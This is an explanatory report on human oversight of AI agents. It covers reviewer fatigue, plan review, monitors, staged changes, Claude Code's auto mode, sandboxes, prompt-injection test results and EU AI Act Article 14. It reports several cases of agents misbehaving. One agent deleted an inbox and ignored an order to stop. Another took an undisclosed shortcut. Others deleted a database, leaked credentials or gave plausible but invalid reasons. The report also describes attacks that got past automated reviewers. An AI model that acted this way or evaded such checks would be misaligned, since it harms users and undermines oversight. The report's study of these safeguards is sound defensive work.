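Review can also give people someone to hold accountable. A rejected loan applicant may want a person who can explain the decision and change it if it was wrong, which requires a reviewer with the time and authority to do so. The professionals Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed mostly saw themselves as acting for their employer, which would do little to reassure the applicant. Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024) reports research in which a human in the loop increased the uptake of automated decisions but lowered their accuracy.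 Acceptance is a benefit if the system is sound, but in that research people were accepting a less accurate process because a human was part of it.

The strongest reason to keep human review even when it adds errors is that some errors are much worse than others. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 payments and a clerk reviews them. The clerk wrongly holds up 20 good payments, costing £10 each, and stops one fraudulent payment of £5,000. Review has caused 19 more errors than it prevented, but the company is £4,800 better off. In medicine, an unnecessary second test may be worth doing to avoid a fatal drug combination. But this benefit depends on the clerk noticing the one fraudulent payment, and reviewers of routine work tend to miss rare dangers.

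This reasoning is more favourable to approval prompts than to second opinions on a diagnosis. A doctor who overrides a correct diagnosis may treat the patient for the wrong disease, whereas a user who refuses a legitimate payment usually just delays it. But delays can also do harm, for example if a patient goes without a medicine because an agent has to wait for permission to order it.

No professionals in the experiments above supervised an agent that changes medical records or makes payments. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) comes closest. Its physicians could see how an AI had used its tools, but they judged its reasoning and conclusions rather than its actions. In the 50 cases where they rejected its reasoning as circular or made up, they almost always ranked its final output below another model's. They were better at telling right outputs from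 wrong ones with this AI than with one that reasoned without tools, although they still trusted some wrong outputs and distrusted some right ones. Reading the reasoning seems to help when its flaws are visible. It would help much less with an agent like the one in AISI's test, which gave plausible but invalid reasons for thinking its targets weren't real.

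## What makes human review work better?

People miss bad actions for different reasons, so a remedy that helps one reviewer may do nothing for another. Someone worn out by prompts needs fewer of them, but someone looking at an unreadable command needs a better prompt. Researchers have proposed many remedies and tested few of them on people:

| Failure | Remedy | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer is worn out | Fewer requests | A simulation in favour, one experiment against |
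| The request shows too little, or the wrong thing | Review of whole plans; prompts that show effects | One experiment on plans, with mixed results; no test of whether people decide better when they see effects |
| The agent does not mention an important decision | Monitors that point it out | Tests of the monitors, but not of people using them |
| The reviewer notices too late | Staged changes and undo | Tests with agents, but no human reviewers |
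| Nobody has the time, skill or authority to check | Breaks, rotation, planted errors, power to stop the work | Mostly proposals |

### Asking less often

*Oversight Has a Capacity*, which compares guards that ask about five and five hundred actions a day, also gives a mathematical model of the difference. The guard is a program that scores the risk of each action, allows those below a threshold and sends the rest to a person. Each request uses up some of that person's attention. After ℓ requests, the chance that they catch a dangerous action is

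r(ℓ) = max(r_min, 1 − s × max(0, ℓ − C))

C is the reviewer's capacity, the number of requests they can answer before their attention starts to drop. After that, the catch rate falls by s with each request until it reaches a floor, r_min. The author sets s at 0.02 and the floor at 0.2. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches everything up to the 25th request, 60% at the 45th and 20% from the 65th onwards.

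In this model, an extra request can reduce the total number of dangerous actions the reviewer catches. Suppose the reviewer is past their capacity and will still see ten dangerous actions before their attention reaches the floor. One more request lowers the chance of catching each of these by two percentage points, so the reviewer catches 0.2 fewer on average. The request is worth making only if there is a better than 20% chance that the reviewer will catch a dangerous action by checking it, and most routine actions are far less likely than that to be dangerous.

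The model was run on 125 actions, 83 of which were risky enough to need approval or blocking. With a reviewer capacity of 25, the safest policy sent 64% of the actions to the reviewer, and 42% of the dangerous ones got through. When the guard sent every action to the reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through.

Only part of this rests on real data. Simple rules and a language model scored the actions, but the author alone decided which were dangerous, and nobody fitted the fatigue curve to human behavior. The author acknowledges that the main result follows directly from the assumed curve. The fatigue model also assumes that a fresh reviewer catches everything, whereas Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session. Fewer requests could keep reviewers like these from getting worse, but they would still miss most dangerous commands.

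The model does suggest a security reason to send fewer actions for human review. If an attacker gets an agent to propose many harmless actions before a harmful one, a guard that flags nearly everything will have tired its reviewer by the time the harmful one arrives. In a simulation with 50 harmless actions, a guard that flagged about 88% of them let the harmful action through 40% of the time. A guard that flagged about 26% let no harmful action through until there were about 100 harmless ones.

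Yan's experiment tested a way to reduce the number of prompts by having 35 participants set rules in advance. For spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, they chose whether the agent could go ahead, had to ask, or must never do it. They saw 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18, but blocked about 20 percentage points less of the agent's overreach than people who were asked about every action.

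The main reason is that participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which only postponed the decision. When the agent asked, they approved 67% of the overreach, compared with 40% among people who answered every prompt. Perhaps having set rules made them feel protected. Some of the gap arises because people who chose "never" did not see those prompts, but more overreach also went through overall. The time saved was too small to distinguish from chance.

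Eighteen prompts in a few minutes may not tire anyone, so this isn't a fair test of the fatigue model. But it does show that fewer prompts don't automatically make people more careful. The 16 "never" rules worked better, blocking 31 actions without needing anyone's attention.

### Asking better questions

If people can answer only a limited number of requests, each one should be about something they can judge. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that approving single actions is already becoming hard to sustain, and lists reviewing plans before execution as one alternative. Plans are a natural choice because Claude Code users reject them far more often than they reject single actions.

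*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested plan review with 248 people. An agent drafted step-by-step plans for six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying by credit card, and then carried them out in a simulation. The researchers compared results when people did and did not take part in each stage. Taking part helped people repair flawed plans and fix errors during execution, but in some tasks their changes made the plan worse. Taking part also increased their mental effort and lowered their confidence in their decisions.

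Taking part also did not teach people when to trust the agent. He et al. suspect that plausible plans misled people into trusting wrong results. These were early agents, and newer ones probably write better plans, so users would have fewer errors to fix and more chances to make good steps worse. Plan review is therefore most useful when the user knows something the agent doesn't, such as which of two invoices is valid.

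Even a good plan can't protect the user if the agent departs from it. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) proposes software that lets routine work proceed within declared limits and calls for review when the agent reaches a predefined checkpoint or behaves unusually, for instance by running up costs. Such software would enforce an approved plan, but it wouldn't catch a wrong account number in a payment that the plan allowed.

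When a person does have to approve a single action, the prompt should show what the action will do. Zhong and colleagues describe a user who asked OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to replace one word in a file. The action would change only that word, but the approval prompt showed a long line of code with its own error handling and offered to stop asking for approval of edits of that type.

Their own design, a file system called YoloFS, shows the user which file the agent is trying to access and what it is trying to do, for example read the user's private key. The user's answer then applies to that file, whichever command is used to open it. This stops an agent from using a shell command to reach a file the user thought was off limits.

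On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code needed 0.4 user interactions per task with YoloFS and 0.9 without it, with similar success rates (99% and 98%). Codex, using a sandbox, also needed 0.4. Because a program answered all the prompts and chose "allow" whenever it could, the test shows that the agent can ask less often, but not whether people make better decisions when they see an action's effect.

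### What a proper check took in a biology laboratory

Some checks are quick enough to be worth an interruption. Passi and Singh observed one in a computational biology laboratory that tests how well coding agents do ordinary research tasks. In one task, an agent had to use video of fruit flies to label each moment of a leg's movement as on the ground or in the air. The lead researcher, Ryo, first looked at a simple plot of the left and right front legs. A walking fly alternates its legs, so one line should rise as the other falls. If it doesn't, Ryo can see at a glance that something has gone wrong, without reading any code.

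A reviewer can't find every error by looking at the plot. One of the programming languages involved numbers video frames from zero and the other from one. If the agent overlooks this when it moves data between them, every label shifts by one frame, but the program runs without errors and the plot still looks plausible. To find the mistake, a reviewer has to know about the two conventions and check how the files line up. They also need to know that the labels make sense only while the fly is walking, since a fly moves its legs differently when it grooms itself.

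In another task, the agent had to compare how fast the flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly's speed happened to be close to the group's average, so the answer fell within the accepted range and the scientists at first counted the task as a success. They discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer.

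The same shortcut would have given a wrong answer with a less typical fly. Biologists who know why variation between flies matters are the most likely to object, but even these specialists missed the shortcut when they looked only at the output. Passi and Singh don't report how long the checks took, but just reading the 7,230-word log they cite from another system would take about half an hour.

The laboratory could reduce this work by describing the method in more detail beforehand, but somebody would then have to write out the steps and anticipate the mistakes. The team also worried that with very detailed instructions, the agent wouldn't have to do the scientific thinking itself, so its success would show little about its competence.

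### Pointing out what the agent did not mention

The fly shortcut was a decision the agent made without drawing attention to it. A monitor, here a second model that reads the record of the work, might have pointed it out. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, October 2026) introduces a benchmark that measures how well monitors point out such decisions in software projects.

One part uses 100 real coding sessions in which the user later objected to something the agent did, such as deleting data the user wanted to keep. The monitor sees only what happened before the objection, and must name the decision that most needs the user's attention and cite the evidence for it. In another part, the researchers changed five documented behaviours in each of 100 programs without causing any existing test to fail. These changes resemble the silent defects that programmers often miss.

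Sun and colleagues also built a tool that organises the record for the monitor. It groups each request with the actions and results that followed, links related activities and keeps a reference to the original source. In the real sessions, the eight models tested cited at least one correct piece of evidence an average of 50.5% of the time with the raw record and 56.4% with the organised one. The best model reached 61%. With the tool, the models' scores for explaining what had changed in the altered programs ranged widely, from 0.16 to 0.73 out of 1.

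A monitor that flags everything would be no help to a tired reviewer. The researchers therefore gave three of the models 50 coding sessions that contained a decision worth raising and 50 that did not. From their results we can calculate d′, the measure of how well a reviewer tells the two apart:

| Monitor and record | Flagged when it should | Flagged when it should not | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, raw | 90% | 88% | 0.1 |
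| GPT-5.6 Luna, organised | 94% | 84% | 0.6 |
| Kimi K3, raw | 50% | 40% | 0.3 |
| Kimi K3, organised | 58% | 30% | 0.7 |
| GLM-5.3, raw | 46% | 36% | 0.3 |
| GLM-5.3, organised | 54% | 16% | 1.1 |

With the raw record, all three models did little better than guessing. The organised record helped each of them, but if one session in ten in ordinary use contained a decision worth raising, even GLM-5.3 would produce 54 useful alerts and 144 unnecessary ones over 1,000 sessions.

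The researchers also connected the tool to Codex and ran five research tasks with and without it. In one task, a new version of a classifier seemed to raise accuracy from 71.7% to 75%, and Codex reported the gain when it didn't have the tool. With the tool, it found that some new training examples were altered copies of the data used to measure accuracy, told the user and kept the old version. In all five tasks, Codex disclosed the problem only when it had the tool. But these were selected cases with one run each, so they show that such a review can catch problems, but not how often it does.

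None of these tests measured whether users act on what a monitor shows them. They may not, since people missed most attacks by compromised agents even when an alert interrupted them, and a clearer display hardly improved accuracy in the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues. A monitor that links to the relevant evidence might do better than a general warning because it shows people where to look, but they would still need to know enough to judge what they find.

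### Making mistakes reversible

Every remedy so far is meant to help a person notice a problem in time, but another approach is to give them more time. YoloFS does this by staging an agent's changes, or holding them separately from the user's real files. The agent works as if its changes had taken effect, but it can't accept them itself. The original files stay as they were until the user reviews and accepts the changes.

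YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent which files the command changed. If something looks wrong, the agent can return to the previous snapshot and try again. YoloFS can ask for permission before the agent does something that can't be undone, such as reading a secret key.

Zhong and colleagues tested the design on 11 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command did hidden damage. For example, a program meant to tidy code layout also deleted two documents. On its own, Claude Code failed to prevent the damage in 10 of the 11 tasks. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight, without being told to look for it.

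In the other three tasks, the agent accepted the damage as part of the job. One command copied a project's source code to a new location and then deleted the original, and the agent took this to be normal. The researchers count these cases as correctable by the user because the changes were still waiting for review. But no user took part, and a reviewer might miss damage that looks like part of the job. The projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so the list of changes was much shorter than it would be after a day's work.

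Still, staging helps the reviewer. If an action is irreversible, review is only useful beforehand, so the agent has to wait. This puts pressure on the person to answer quickly, and they must predict the result from a description. If the action is reversible, the agent can carry on, and the person can review the actual result later, when they are alert, together with related changes. A shop owner who finds on Friday that an agent misfiled Monday's invoices has lost little if the old folders are still there.

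The delay has to be long enough for someone to notice the problem, and someone has to check the changes before it ends. Otherwise the final "accept" button becomes another prompt that people click without reading. A set of staged changes can also grow so large that nobody wants to review it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest having the agent finish one logical unit of work and then show all of its changes together, which would keep each review manageable. They have not tested this.

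Undo also works only within the system that provides it. Restoring a folder doesn't recall an email or bring back a payment. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that agents prefer reversible versions of an action where they exist, such as drafts, trial runs and recycle bins. An agent could also schedule a payment for the next day. A similar delay would have given someone at PocketOS time to step in.

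### Giving reviewers time and authority

Better software won't help a reviewer who has no time to use it. Mitchell and colleagues list measures for organisations, mostly drawn from research on other kinds of automation. These include enforced breaks and shifts that divide long tasks among several people. Reviewers could also alternate between working with and without AI, which should reduce fatigue and preserve their skills. Another proposal is to separate roles so that the reviewer doesn't benefit from approving the work. The maintainer who refused malicious code from AISI's agent did not stand to benefit from approving it.

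These measures are sensible, but Mitchell and colleagues report no trial of them with people who oversee agents. So it is unclear how long a shift should be or how many agents one person can supervise. An organisation that adopts the measures will have to find out for itself, and the best way is to plant known errors.

A planted error is a faulty piece of work or a dangerous request that the organisation knows about and has made harmless. If the reviewer misses it, Mitchell and colleagues suggest a break, a rotation or retraining. It takes many planted errors to judge one person, though, because a reviewer who catches nine of ten could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 55% to almost 100%.

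Planted errors might also improve review directly. In *Looks Fine to Me*, programmers fixed more of the planted defects after seeing how they had done on earlier ones, although practice could explain the improvement. People may also pay more attention when they expect to find a problem, as players in the approval game seemed to.

Reviewers may learn to recognise the planted errors and get better only at those. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that a company could use the data to judge their performance. A reviewer who fears a bad score might refuse anything unfamiliar, so the organisation should track false alarms too.

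A reviewer who spots a problem must be able to act on it. Passi and Singh want organisations to specify who may halt an agent, withdraw its credentials, demand a rerun or contest a result before anyone relies on it. They also want organisations to treat this work as part of the reviewer's job and provide time, training and staff for it. The recruiters and bankers who were unwilling to challenge their employer's guidelines show why formal permission matters.

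A reviewer with the authority to stop an agent also needs a technical means of doing so. Yan cites a safety researcher who had told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox without confirming, and did not stop when she told it to. She had the authority to stop it, but her instructions were only text that the model could fail to follow. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* lists what a person in her position needs, including the ability to pause the agent, revoke its credentials and restore a safe state.

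### Does friction defeat the purpose?

All of this takes effort, and people use agents to save effort. An owner who has to approve each step of sorting the mail may save little by using an agent. One especially demanding proposal, from Mitchell and colleagues, is that reviewers record their own decision before they see the agent's. This should prevent anchoring, but it requires reviewers to do much of the work themselves. Mitchell and colleagues also acknowledge early evidence that people may dislike systems designed to reduce over-reliance. Users who find the checks annoying may turn them off, as many Claude Code users did with approval prompts.

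Passi and Singh reply that what matters is where to put the friction. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions to finish a task, three of which, such as payments, can't be undone. Reading a prompt for every action, at 20 seconds each, would take more than an hour. Spending two minutes on each irreversible action would take six minutes and allow a much closer look, so the owner would keep most of the benefit of delegation.

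This reply is convincing only if someone can pick out the few actions that matter, which is hard to do by asking which ones are dangerous. On the difficult cases in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, the guard could catch every dangerous action only by also flagging nearly every safe one. Three simulated reviewers, all language models told to play different characters, agreed only moderately about what was risky. The cautious reviewer judged 45 of the 125 actions safe, while the pragmatic one judged 87 safe.

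It is usually easier to tell in advance whether an action can be undone than whether it will be harmful. A company can list actions that can't be undone, such as sending a message, paying a bill, permanently deleting a file or accessing a password or other secret, and require approval for them whether or not they look suspicious. The list will be incomplete, and it won't catch a reversible mistake that nobody notices until the backups have expired. But it gives the reviewer a small number of decisions worth reading.

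## Can automated checks and limits on access take the reviewer's place?

If people review only the few actions that can't be undone, software has to handle the rest. One option is an automated reviewer, which judges each action much as a person would at an approval prompt. The other is to limit what the agent can access, so that some actions are impossible no matter how justified they seem. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* also distinguishes between supervising what an agent does and restricting what it can do.

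Suppose the shop owner's agent receives a fake invoice for £5,000. An automated reviewer might or might not detect that the owner never authorised the payment. A spending cap of £500 stops the payment either way, but it lets through a fake invoice for £400 and holds up a genuine one for £640.

| Substitute | How it works | What it costs the user | What it can't stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated reviewer | A model judges risky actions before they run | Delay, computing costs, some wrongly blocked work | Harm it fails to recognise |
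| Sandbox | The operating system confines the agent to certain folders and connections | Setup, and again for each new need | Damage to whatever is inside |
| Least privilege | The agent's account or key covers only its task | Working out what each task needs | Misuse of the access it has |
| Spending cap | The payment system refuses larger amounts | Large genuine payments wait | Fraud below the cap |
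| Blocked destinations | A gateway refuses connections to unapproved sites | New sites need approval | Leaks through an approved site |

### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Claude Code's auto mode, a well-documented automated reviewer, puts each action through a fixed order of checks, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*. The user's own rules come first, with some exceptions. Claude Code then allows most actions that only read, and most edits inside the project folder, which the user can review later. Nearly everything else, including most shell commands, goes to a second model that allows or blocks it. Auto mode suspends very broad rules, such as one that allows any Python program, because they would let the most dangerous commands bypass the second model.

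The reviewer reads the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls. It does not read the agent's explanations, or the files and web pages the agent has opened. Anthropic left out the explanations so that the agent could not talk the reviewer into a bad decision, and left out the files and web pages so that instructions planted in them could not reach the reviewer. But this can also hide where a detail came from. For example, if the agent cancels a job the user never named, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked the job up or guessed.

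Most actions need only a quick yes-or-no check, which errs towards blocking. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, this check alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones. A slower check reconsiders whatever the quick one flags. It cut the false-alarm rate to 0.4%, but let through a few more of the dangerous actions. In published tests, the full system missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted and 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic data leaks. After later improvements, it missed 7% of a set of synthetic attacks from the safety company Apollo Research.

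The 17% miss rate is the most realistic of these figures but also the least certain. With only 52 actions, the true rate could be about 9% to 30%. The test also included only actions that an employee had refused or somebody had flagged afterwards, so it leaves out any that nobody noticed. Even so, a catch rate of 83% and a false-alarm rate of 0.4% give a d′ of about 3.6. That is twice the score of the people in Yan's experiment who answered every prompt, though they judged different actions.

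### What it refuses, and when it asks

By default, auto mode never approves sending private code or secrets to an outside destination, even if the user asks for it. The user has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand. Most other blocks are conditional. For example, auto mode stops mass deletions in cloud storage and changes to live systems unless the user has clearly asked for that particular action. A general request to tidy up is not enough. Anthropic lets users and organisations add their own absolute prohibitions, but according to its settings guide, replacing the built-in list instead of adding to it removes the rule against leaking data.

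If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the approval prompts come back. The person also gets a prompt when an action matches an "ask" rule they have written, when the agent uses certain tools that require consent, and the first time the agent tries to read a file outside the project. When the agent runs unattended, a blocked action doesn't run, but the agent keeps working.

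Users can also set limits in conversation, such as telling the agent not to publish anything until they have looked at it. The reviewer enforces the limit only while that message remains in the text it reads. The limit can disappear when the software condenses a long session, as instructions did in 28 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected. Anthropic therefore recommends a "deny" rule to anyone who needs a guarantee. Auto mode also encourages the agent to continue without asking clarifying questions, so users have fewer chances to correct a misunderstanding.

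### Was there less harm in real sessions?

Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers compared auto mode with people in an artificial setting. To study real use, Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged for review. A model graded how much harm each session contained and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm (comparable to deleting rows from a live database, or worse) that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode had the lower rate at every level of severity.

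This evidence is useful because real users had something to lose, but they weren't randomly assigned to a mode. Developers who work on live systems may be more likely to keep manual approval because mistakes there can do more damage, and their sessions would then contain more serious harm whichever mode they used. Some manual sessions may also have involved less reliable agents, because auto mode doesn't support older models such as Claude Opus 4.5.

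The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. Suppose people run 100,000 sessions in each mode, and the safety systems flag 1,000 of the manual ones and 3,000 of the automatic ones. At Anthropic's rates, 63 manual sessions and 72 automatic ones would contain serious harm, so auto mode would have more harmful sessions despite its lower percentage. This could happen if, for example, the safety systems flagged attempts that the automated reviewer had blocked.

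Some of the bias may be in the opposite direction. If people leave auto mode running for longer, each session contains more actions and more chances for something to go wrong, so the difference per action could be larger than the published one. Anthropic didn't publish the number of sessions or the share it flagged in each mode, so outsiders can't tell which bias is larger. Randomly assigning willing users to a mode for a few weeks would resolve most of this uncertainty.

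### An outside test of prompt injection

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test how well coding agents resist indirect prompt injection. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, ten times each, with the versions of Claude Code and Codex current on 17 July 2026. An attack counted as successful if it would have led to irreversible harm in real use, such as fraud or the theft of sensitive data.

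| Model | Setting | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | Auto mode | 0% |
| Anthropic's latest models, on average | No reviewer | 0.09% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Automatic review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Full access | 19.03% |

Auto mode contributed little to the result of zero, because Anthropic's models resisted almost every attack without it. Many more attacks got past OpenAI's models, and OpenAI's automated reviewer cut the number that succeeded by about 69%. Anthropic's test is therefore better evidence for the value of OpenAI's reviewer than for the value of auto mode. Auto mode seems to matter more in browser tasks. The Decoder notes that Opus 5's perfect score in 129 browser scenarios holds only with auto mode switched on.

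Trajectory Labs developed the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that was not in the comparison. The tested models had therefore not faced these attacks before, but nobody had adapted the attacks to them either, as a determined attacker would. Repeating a scenario ten times also provides little information about other scenarios, so despite the result of zero, attacks could still work in up to about 4% of similar scenarios.

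In late August, Willison (2026) reported that Johann Rehberger, a prompt injection researcher, had found an attack on Opus 5 in auto mode. Rehberger says it works 80% of the time. We can't infer from one attack how often attacks succeed overall, but it shows that the protection was incomplete. The products have also changed since July, so the figures don't describe current models. OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September.

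### Making some actions impossible

A sandbox limits what an agent can do even when nobody recognises an attack. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes one in which the agent can change files only in its working folder and can connect only to approved sites, through a gateway outside the sandbox. Both limits are necessary. A hijacked agent with unrestricted network access could send out any secret it can read, and one that could change files anywhere could break out of the sandbox and then reach the network.

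The operating system enforces both barriers on every program the agent starts. This helps with commands that human and automated reviewers misjudge because the text hides what the commands will do. The agent can also work inside the barriers without asking the user for permission. Anthropic's employees saw 84% fewer permission prompts.

Least privilege applies the same idea to accounts and keys. If PocketOS's key had only allowed changes to web domains, the agent could not have used it to delete the database. A stricter arrangement withholds the key from the agent. Anthropic describes agents that can use an outside service but never see the credential for it, so planted instructions can't make them reveal it.

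Limits on access can also prevent harm when the user has been fooled. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an Anthropic employee into giving Claude Code harmful instructions, and the agent leaked credentials in 24 of 25 runs. A reviewer that checks whether the user authorised an action would have little reason to object, because the instructions came from the user. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the agent's access to files and connections would have prevented the leaks.

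But limits on access can fail when the people who set them overlook a risk. Anthropic had to fix a flaw that let files leave its sandbox through an approved destination. The sandbox worked as designed, but its designers had not considered everything that somebody could do at such a destination. Isolation also causes practical problems. When Anthropic ran one of its agents inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer within the user's own, any failure at startup made the product unusable. Companies also found that their security software could not monitor activity inside the virtual machine.

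Many of the rules people care about can't be turned into hard limits. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined the security rules that developers write for Claude Code in plain language. An automated classification suggested that the built-in controls could enforce 16.6% of them, and comparison with human judgements showed that this figure was too high. A rule such as "never commit secrets" depends on what a file contains, while a permission rule matches only things like a command or a location. A person or a model still has to judge whether the agent is following the rules that the controls can't enforce.

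### Using limits and judgement together

OpenAI combines automated checks with limits on access in Codex, which by default works in a sandbox with no network access, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Codex's automated reviewer considers only requests to go beyond the sandbox. In Trębacz and colleagues' illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from inside the company, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the remaining 720 and refused seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask a person after the other three.

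In tests, the reviewer caught 90.3% of the synthetic dangerous actions that went beyond the user's wishes. But harmful actions that stay inside the sandbox never reach it, and Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intentions could make a request look harmless.

Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026), in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, describe a system for agents that operate a computer through its screen, where menus and messages from strangers appear side by side. The system hides the whole screen from the model that acts, then uncovers only the parts outsiders can't change, such as a program's own buttons. A second model reads the hidden parts but can't take any action.

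Sometimes the acting model needs a hidden value, such as the account number in an emailed invoice. The system first works out from trusted sources, without looking at the email, which values are acceptable. It then checks whether the emailed number is one of them. An attacker can make this check fail but can't choose a number that will pass. The system therefore doesn't have to judge from an email's text whether it is genuine.

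No attack succeeded in the researchers' tests. The agent completed 86.2% of one set of tasks, compared with 18.5% for an earlier design that shut out outside content more strictly. The protection depends on the user having listed trustworthy sites and contacts in advance, and on nobody having broken into them. It also can't help when no trusted source has the answer, as with an invoice from a new supplier.

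### The dispute over human approval

Some security specialists argue that companies rely too much on human approval. Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, says that people asked to approve one action after another start well, "and pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing* reports that Brandwine compares them to nurses who stop responding to alarms after weeks of false ones. Amazon instead prohibits certain destructive actions, sets a maximum level of access for each agent, and narrows that access for each task. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) reports similar advice from the Black Hat security conference, as companies expect to deploy agents by the thousands.

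Sarginson (2026), however, argues in *Why human-in-the-loop authorization is essential for securing AI agents* that security requires human authorisation that others can verify. The case for requiring it is good when actions are consequential. If a payment needs the owner's fingerprint or a physical security key, a hijacked agent can't complete it alone, even if an attacker has completely misled the agent and its automated reviewer. The fingerprint proves that the owner approved the payment, but they may have done so without reading it.

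The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they mostly concern different requests. Brandwine's argument is about repeated approvals, and it is much weaker for a once-a-month request to move a large sum. Amazon hasn't abandoned human review either. According to Wharton, the business school, the company added reviews by senior engineers for AI-assisted changes after a failure in which it lost orders. Those engineers examine a finished change, which is a different task from clicking through a series of prompts.

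Anthropic's advice also falls between the two. It made auto mode the default but tells people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. In March it conceded that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully checked every action. Organisations that use its configuration for American health-privacy law still start in manual mode. This division seems sensible, but it depends on people paying more attention when a request is rare and important. That is plausible, but none of the companies has published a test of it with agents.

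### Who notices when the automated reviewer is wrong?

A wrongly blocked action is easy to notice because Claude Code shows a notification and lists the action, which the user can approve for another try. But a dangerous action that the reviewer wrongly allows looks like any other completed step. In auto mode, possibly nobody has seen it, whereas a person who approves a bad command has at least had it on their screen and may remember it when something breaks.

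Such mistakes can only be found afterwards, if at all. OpenAI (2026) keeps logs of what its employees ask Codex to do, what the agent does and which requests its reviewer approves. When other security software raises an alarm, a separate AI agent reads the logs and passes its analysis to the security team. People make the final judgement, but only about incidents that set off an alarm, and after receiving an AI's account of what happened.

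An organisation could also check a random sample of the actions its automated reviewer allowed, and plant dangerous commands to see whether the reviewer stops them. This would be easier than testing people, who would get tired of thousands of planted commands and might resent them. It is also more important, because an automated reviewer misses the same dangerous commands for everyone who uses it. An attacker who finds a way past a popular reviewer can try it on all its users, whereas a careless user endangers their own company. Once someone finds the flaw, the vendor can repair it for all users at once.

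Amazon assigns responsibility through what Brandwine calls "accountability end to end". Each agent has its own identity, and the logs record which employee it acted for. If the agent causes an outage, the person who deployed it is responsible, even if they never approved the step that caused it. IBM also wants people to be accountable at every stage of AI development, and warns that merely putting a human in the loop amounts to "liability laundering".

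It is better to name a responsible person in advance than to look for one after an accident, but the person who deploys an agent controls only part of the risk. They can decide what the agent can access, but they can't inspect how a vendor's automated reviewer makes decisions, and Anthropic warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety". Holding the deployer responsible for everything would make them the moral crumple zone that Passi and Singh describe. It would be fairer to divide responsibility according to who could have prevented the failure. If an automated reviewer had approved the deletion at PocketOS, the company would be responsible for leaving a powerful key where the agent could find it, the hosting company for deleting the data without a delay, and the reviewer's vendor for the approval.

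## What do law and official guidance ask of the human overseer?

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, has special rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. It divides some of the responsibility for overseeing these systems between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The deployer must then assign suitable people to oversee it.

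### What the overseer must be able to do

The text in the European Commission's *Article 14* lists five things that the provider must enable the overseer to do. For an agent that sorts job applications, they might mean the following:

| Clause | The overseer must be able to | For example, a recruiter could |
|---|---|---|
| 14(4)(a) | Understand the system's abilities and limits, and watch for anomalies | Know that the agent misreads CVs with unusual layouts, and notice a jump in rejections |
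| 14(4)(b) | Remain aware of automation bias | Remember that the agent's ranking may sway their own view |
| 14(4)(c) | Interpret the output correctly | Know what a score of 62 means |
| 14(4)(d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Interview someone the agent rejected |
| 14(4)(e) | Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | Halt the agent before it sends rejection emails |

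The provider has to enable these things only "as appropriate and proportionate". Oversight must also match the system's risks, autonomy and setting, so an agent that rejects applicants by itself needs stronger controls than one that suggests a ranking. The provider can build controls into the system or specify measures for the deployer to take, such as reviewing every rejected application again.

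The requirement for a safe halt is harder to meet with an agent than with a program that only produces a score. If someone stops an agent after it has deleted the old records but before it has saved the new ones, the stop causes the damage. A stop button also works only if someone presses it in time, and the deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds.

Article 14 doesn't set a minimum share of mistakes that the overseer must catch, or require anyone to measure that share. A provider could supply a clear manual, a readable score and a working stop button, and the recruiter could still miss most of the agent's mistakes. The article prescribes a specific check only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This rule doesn't apply to policing, migration, border control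 or asylum if it would be disproportionate under EU or national law, although a false match could do great harm in those areas.

The AI Act explicitly names automation bias, which is unusual for a law. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, find the choice somewhat arbitrary, because the Act names no other cognitive bias and the legislative history doesn't explain why it names this one. They also argue that the causes of automation bias don't match how the Act divides responsibility. For example, the provider has to help the recruiter stay aware of the bias, but the employer decides how many applications the recruiter must review in an hour.

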